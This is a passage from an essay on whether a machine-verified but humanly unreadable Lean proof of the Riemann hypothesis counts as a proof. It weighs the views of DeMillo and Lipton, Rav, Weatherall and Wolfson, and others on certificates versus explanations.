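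Another example uses the generalized hypothesis, which Alpöge's code also proves. Gary Miller published a fast test for prime numbers in 1976, and Eric Bach later showed that it is enough to run it with every base a up to

```
2 · (ln n)²
```

For a number n just below 10¹⁰⁰, the test uses about 106,000 bases. If n fails for any base, it is certainly composite, and if it passes for all of them, it is prime, provided the generalized hypothesis holds. Before November 2026, a careful user had to report a number that passed as "prime, if the hypothesis is true", but can now report it as "prime". The practical gain is small, because another fast method, known since 2002, needs no such assumption.

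Mathematicians can remove the condition from either theorem knowing only that the hypothesis is true. They can't always do this for theorems that assume a version of the hypothesis for larger number systems, because Alpöge's five theorems don't cover all of those versions.

### Proofs that people can share

De Toffoli and Duede think the flood of formal proofs should make mathematicians reconsider what they want from a proof. They write that for most of history, people had to grasp the ideas that make a theorem true to prove it. Those ideas grew out of existing mathematics, and other people could learn and extend them. People therefore have to be able to understand and share a proof for it to serve its purpose.

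If a colleague doubts a lemma in an ordinary proof, the author can explain it another way, try an example or point to the idea behind it, so the colleague ends up with their own reasons to accept it. If the colleague doubts a lemma in the Riemann code, all anyone can do is run the checker again, which will give the same result without showing why the lemma holds.

*The Work of Mathematical Production in the Age of AI* (2026) describes what readers lose when AI writes a paper. A mathematical paper used to document that somebody had worked through the material, so readers could presume that its author understood it. The essay compares two hypothetical papers with identical text, one written without AI and the other entirely by AI. Both support their theorems equally well, but only the first gives readers reason to presume that someone understood the material. A person who studies the AI's paper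 closely and explains it can supply that understanding.

That last possibility is a problem for any definition of proof based on intelligibility. Suppose nobody understands the Riemann code today and a hundred people do in five years. If someone has to understand a proof for it to count as one, the same file will have become a proof without changing. If it only has to be understandable, the code may already be a proof, but nobody can tell yet. Teller's point also applies, since nearly every proof is unintelligible to nearly everyone.

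Duede's two positions are consistent if we distinguish knowledge from proof. In his paper with Davey, he allows that a checker can give us knowledge of a theorem through a proof that no human could survey. In his essay with De Toffoli, he denies that the Riemann code is the kind of proof mathematics needs. One can therefore say that we know the hypothesis is true but still lack a proof that people can share.

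### DeMillo and Lipton's three arguments

DeMillo and Lipton go further and say that an unreadable machine proof "fails to function as a proof at all". Their argument dates from a 1979 paper they wrote with Alan Perlis against formal verification of computer programs. They argued that proof is a social process, in which mathematicians come to believe a theorem after others have read, criticized, generalized and used it. In November 2026 DeMillo and Lipton applied this argument to the 722 manuscripts that OpenAI had released the month before, not to the Riemann proof.

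DeMillo and Lipton's argument from specification concludes that a machine can give a flawless proof of the wrong statement, and that important definitions are never finished. Their example is Leonhard Euler's formula for solids with flat faces, V − E + F = 2, where V, E and F are the numbers of corners, edges and faces. A cube gives 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. The formula fails for a picture frame, which gives 0, and for a cube with a smaller cube hollowed out inside, which gives 16 − 24 + 12 = 4. Euler could not exclude such shapes because the necessary concepts did not exist in 1750. Mathematicians took another century of counterexamples and debate to find the right definition.

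A formal statement can mistranslate a theorem, as earlier sections showed, but the size of that danger depends on the theorem. The Riemann hypothesis takes a few lines to state, with definitions that many people have used. Formalization would also have helped with Euler's formula. A formal statement would have had to say which solids it covered, and if it had included the picture frame, no sound checker would have accepted a proof. Formalization could not have chosen a good definition, though, and DeMillo and Lipton are right that mathematicians learned from arguing about that. They are wrong to predict that provers will "always report *FAILED*" on truly interesting theorems, because Lean had already accepted a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem when they wrote.

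The regress argument is that every checker must itself be checked. Ken Thompson showed in 1984 that you can't trust a program just by inspecting its source code, because the compiler that translates it could be corrupt. DeMillo and Lipton list what a user of Lean must trust, from the AI model that wrote the proof to the kernel's programmers. They cite the soundness bugs of summer 2026 and warn of a "Single Point of Collapse", where one false lemma deep in a shared library could let people "prove" anything. Informal mathematics is less fragile, since a mathematician who derives something absurd stops and looks for the mistake.

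The model doesn't belong on their list, because the kernel checks a proof the same way whoever wrote it. The rest of the regress is real, but it also applies to people, since a referee can make a mistake and so can whoever checks the referee. We can't end the regress in either case, but we have never needed to in order to know things. We need the remaining risk to be small, and several checkers built with different tools make it smaller. The warning about a collapse is still worth taking seriously for enormous libraries that nobody reads, but a false lemma could get in only if a checker were faulty or someone added a bad axiom, which `#print axioms` would reveal.

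In their argument from utility, DeMillo and Lipton grant that the statement is right and the checker flawless, and ask, "So what?" Other people use a proof by applying its techniques elsewhere. DeMillo and Lipton say a verified but unreadable proof conveys a single bit, whether it was verified, and compare it to knowing the trillionth digit of π.

A single bit can still matter if other results depend on it. Many conditional theorems depended on the Riemann hypothesis, while hardly anything depends on the trillionth digit of π. DeMillo and Lipton anticipate this argument and reply that nobody systematically edits mathematics by "detaching *if* clauses", and that interesting results that assume a conjecture remain valid whether or not it is true.

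A theorem that assumes the Riemann hypothesis, such as "if the Riemann hypothesis holds, then the error in counting primes is below this bound", would be true even if the hypothesis were false. But a false condition implies everything, so "if the Riemann hypothesis holds, then 1 = 2" would be true as well. We would then learn nothing from the conditional theorem about how many primes there are. Its proof might still contain a good method, but the theorem could no longer be used to establish the bound.

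Mathematicians also care about removing such conditions. In 1923 G. H. Hardy and John Littlewood proved that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes, assuming a weak form of the generalized Riemann hypothesis. In 1937 Ivan Vinogradov proved the same result without the assumption, and the theorem is named after him.

Vinogradov's achievement also supports part of DeMillo and Lipton's argument. To avoid the assumption, he found a new way to estimate sums over primes, which number theorists have used on many other problems. The Riemann code removes the assumption from a great many theorems, but a mathematician who uses it only as a certificate learns no new method. Knowing only that a theorem is true is therefore worth more than DeMillo and Lipton allow, but much less than also learning a method.

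They accept that a machine proof can become mathematics if people extract an insight from the code, criticize it and connect it with what they already know. They invite AI companies to present one interesting result at a meeting of the American Mathematical Society and take questions from the floor. *A Polemical Overreach* (Lipton, 2019) treated it as an open question whether formal verification would "help provide explanations". By the end of November 2026 there was some evidence that it could, since the guides to the Riemann proof started from the Lean code.

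### What a proof carries besides truth

Critics of opaque proofs often quote the geometer and Fields medallist William Thurston. In 1994 he described mathematicians' task as finding ways for people to understand and think about mathematics. Weatherall and Wolfson quote his account of the four-colour controversy, in which he says that people wanted to understand the proof even though few doubted it or the theorem. Thurston compared them to new computer users who print out the first 10,000 primes and then find that they didn't really want a list of answers.

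The mathematician Yehuda Rav's 1999 essay *Why Do We Prove Theorems?* gives the fullest account of what proofs provide besides showing that a theorem is true. *Mathematics in the Age of the Reproduction of Intelligence* (Enayat, 2026) summarizes Rav's view that proofs contain methods, constructions, strategies and concepts, and connect one problem with others, while a theorem is only a short public summary of that content. Rav also holds that new methods and concepts come from the search for proofs.

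Rav imagined a machine called PYTHIAGORA that could tell whether any mathematical statement is true, though he knew no such machine is possible. Hilbert's followers might call it utopia, but Rav thought it would be the end of mathematics.

We can try the machine on a problem related to the report's earlier example, that n³ − n is always divisible by 3. We ask whether n⁵ − n is always divisible by 5, and the answer is yes. The answer is also yes for 7, but no for 4, 6, 8 and 9. It looks as if n^k − n is always divisible by k exactly when k is prime. We ask whether the divisibility holds for every prime, and the answer is yes. Then we ask whether it fails for every larger number that isn't prime, and the answer is no. After more questions we find the smallest exception, 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17.

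These answers have taught us something. They confirmed half of a good guess, saved us from believing the other half, and turned up a strange number that we would like to explain. They don't explain it. A proof shows that the rule holds for a number k above 1 exactly when k has no repeated prime factor and, for each of its prime factors p, k − 1 is divisible by p − 1:

```
k = 561 = 3 × 11 × 17      k − 1 = 560
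560 / 2  = 280
560 / 10 = 56
560 / 16 = 35
```

With this we can see what is special about 561, test 1,105 ourselves, and look for larger examples, instead of asking the machine about each number separately. We might never think to ask about p − 1 if we had only the list of answers, because it comes from an idea about remainders.

Bare answers would advance mathematics, but only as far as people could think of good questions, and many good questions come from understanding earlier proofs. Rav's machine wouldn't end mathematics as long as people still wanted explanations, but it would make part of the subject more like an observational science. Cutts (2026), in *AI is turning math into a science*, writes that mathematicians have been used to being both the telescope and the astronomer. With AI systems as the telescope, mathematicians would have more to interpret.

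An opaque formal proof is also better than one of the machine's one-word answers, because people can analyze its steps, as they did with the Riemann proof.

### Correct proofs with little value and wrong ones with a lot

Weatherall, a philosopher of science, and Wolfson, a mathematician, call a proof correct if someone could formalize it. They argue that correctness is neither sufficient nor necessary for a proof to have "epistemic value", which means doing for mathematics what proofs are supposed to do.

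They argue that correctness isn't enough, because the theorem may be of no interest or nobody may learn anything from the proof. They quote the geometer Yuri Manin's view that definitions do more than proofs to make mathematics precise. A program can keep deriving theorems about a badly chosen definition without helping anyone. They also say that a proof no mathematician can understand does not contribute to what mathematicians are doing.

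To show that correctness isn't necessary, they describe mistakes that led to important mathematics. In 1895 Henri Poincaré published the paper that founded algebraic topology, the study of shapes by algebraic methods. It had so many errors that he wrote five supplements. One of his mistakes was to claim that a three-dimensional space must be a sphere if it passes a certain algebraic test. He found a counterexample himself and then asked a better question, the Poincaré conjecture. Work on that and related conjectures led to four Fields Medals, one of which the winner declined along with a million-dollar prize.

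Weatherall and Wolfson regard formal logic as a mathematical theory of how mathematicians reason, much as the theory of gravitation describes how planets move. They argue that good proofs can usually be formalized because logicians designed their systems to make that possible. In their view, calling a proof good because it can be formalized is like saying that the Earth goes round the Sun because a theory predicts it.

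These examples show that correctness and value are different, but not that correctness is unnecessary. As Weatherall and Wolfson admit, Poincaré's false claim didn't justify believing anything. Its value came from later, correct work. They also concede that a theorem with no digestible proof can be worth knowing because it helps to prove others. The Riemann hypothesis is the clearest example, since many results depend on it. It is also as interesting as any statement in mathematics, so their worry about pointless theorems doesn't apply. Their objection that nobody has learned why it is true does apply, for now.

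The two proposed proofs of November 20 are a good test of their view. Masullo's flawed but readable draft could have considerable epistemic value if its ideas turn out to be useful elsewhere, as Poincaré's mistakes did, but only Alpöge's code settled the question that both proofs were about.

### Truth now, understanding later

Many mathematicians take the middle position that a verified proof nobody understands settles whether the theorem is true, but leaves explaining it as an open problem. Tao's account of digestion fits this view, and so does the way the Lean community handled the Riemann proof, certifying the result without suggesting that the work was finished.

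The history of mathematics gives this position some support. DeMillo and Lipton themselves mention the prime number theorem, which describes roughly how many primes there are below a large number. About fifty years after the first proofs, Paul Erdős and Atle Selberg found one that uses only elementary methods, and mathematicians admired it even though nobody had doubted the theorem. DeMillo and Lipton use this example to show that mathematics has never been only about being first, but it shows equally well that people keep looking for good proofs of theorems they already know to be true.

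In some recent cases, the formal proof came first. Moradifam reports that in early 2026 GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle produced a Lean proof for Erdős Problem 728, which the mathematician Nat Sothanaphan then turned into a conventional proof for human readers. That problem is far smaller than the Riemann hypothesis, but the example shows that a Lean proof can be a starting point for an explanation.

Mathematicians may understand an opaque machine proof differently from one they wrote themselves. Moradifam suggests that they have often understood proofs by constructing them, and that with an opaque proof they have to interpret something they didn't build. This may be less of a change than it sounds, because most people have always learned most proofs from someone else's text. But it is new that a proof may have no author who knows which step matters.

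The weakness of the middle position is that nobody is obliged to explain the proofs. Collas (2026) separates the "residue" of mathematical work, countable products such as papers and theorems, from the shared understanding that people rebuild by studying it. As AI reduces the effort of producing residue towards zero, people may stop turning it back into understanding. This risk is greatest for the obscure results in a bulk release.

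### Where the disagreement lies

Part of the dispute is about the word "proof". Suppose we call a checked derivation a "certificate" and an account that people can follow an "explanation". Then almost everyone who accepts the checks can agree that in November 2026 the Riemann hypothesis had a certificate but no full explanation. John Burgess and De Toffoli have argued, in a paper that Weatherall and Wolfson cite, that many disputes over the Standard View are merely about terminology. Swart (1980) tried to avoid the problem by introducing a new category between a conjecture and a theorem. New terms wouldn't settle every disagreement, because people also use "proof" to decide who deserves credit, a prize or a place in a journal, and those are decisions about what to reward.

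Yu and Jia (2025) argue in *Truth Without Comprehension* that the opacity of some proofs may be permanent. They point to results in logic showing that some true statements have long proofs that cannot be made much shorter within a given system, and they think AI systems may already be producing proofs that nobody can compress. Their best example is a 2016 computer search by an older kind of program. It showed that you cannot colour every whole number from 1 to 7,825 red or blue without giving the same colour to all three numbers in some solution of a² + b² = c². The proof takes up about 200 terabytes and consists of an enormous number of cases, and there may be no better reason for the result than that every case fails.

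Yu and Jia propose as a principle that every proof should have at least one simplified version that a given reader can check with limited time and effort. They admit that some proofs may have no such version, in which case mathematics would divide into a part that people can understand and a part that they can't.

The results in logic don't tell us which theorems belong to which part. Related results, going back to Kurt Gödel, show that some statements have far shorter proofs in a stronger system, so a proof that looks incompressible may only be so in the system we are using. The Riemann proof turned out to be very compressible. Alpöge wrote of his code, "I bet most is unnecessary in the end," and the compact edition of 76,000 lines soon confirmed it. At ten seconds a line, the original would take about 24 years of full-time work to read, and the compact edition about five weeks. Ten seconds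 is far too little to understand a line of Lean, but the comparison shows how much of the difficulty came from the way the proof was first written.

The style of AI proofs may also become less of an obstacle as readers learn to expect it. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) finds that AI proofs differ from human ones more often as the statements get more complex. AI proofs tend to rebuild results from the foundations where a person would cite an established shortcut, and this difference is partly predictable.

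Another reason to expect that people will come to understand the Riemann proof is that Claude used mathematics specialists already know, including theta lifts and much of the number theory of the past 50 years. By contrast, Peter Sarnak, a number theorist at Princeton, has proposed a test in which a prover must settle a deep conjecture without being given any human mathematics. He expects provers to fail, because the known proofs of such theorems need theories that people developed over a long time. Gamburd quotes him as saying that if a machine ever passed, we could know that important statements are true without understanding why. Gamburd also distinguishes proofs that are merely unread from proofs that no human could read in a lifetime. On the evidence so far, the Riemann proof belongs to the first group.

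The parties also disagree about who has to know a result. Buzzard's idea of making it fit in your brain is about one person. DeMillo and Lipton think a community accepts theorems, but only by reading them. Defenders of certificates also rely on a community, but they count its proof checkers as part of how it knows things. The classification of finite simple groups supports the defenders on this point, since mathematicians relied on it for decades without anyone following all of it.

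But the classification of finite simple groups shows why understanding is harder to delegate than knowledge. You can know that a theorem is true because someone reliable told you, but to understand its proof you have to follow the argument yourself. When mathematicians say they understand the classification, they mean that about 100 people wrote the argument and that someone could explain each part. In early December 2026, nobody could explain the central part of the Riemann proof, including the man who released it.
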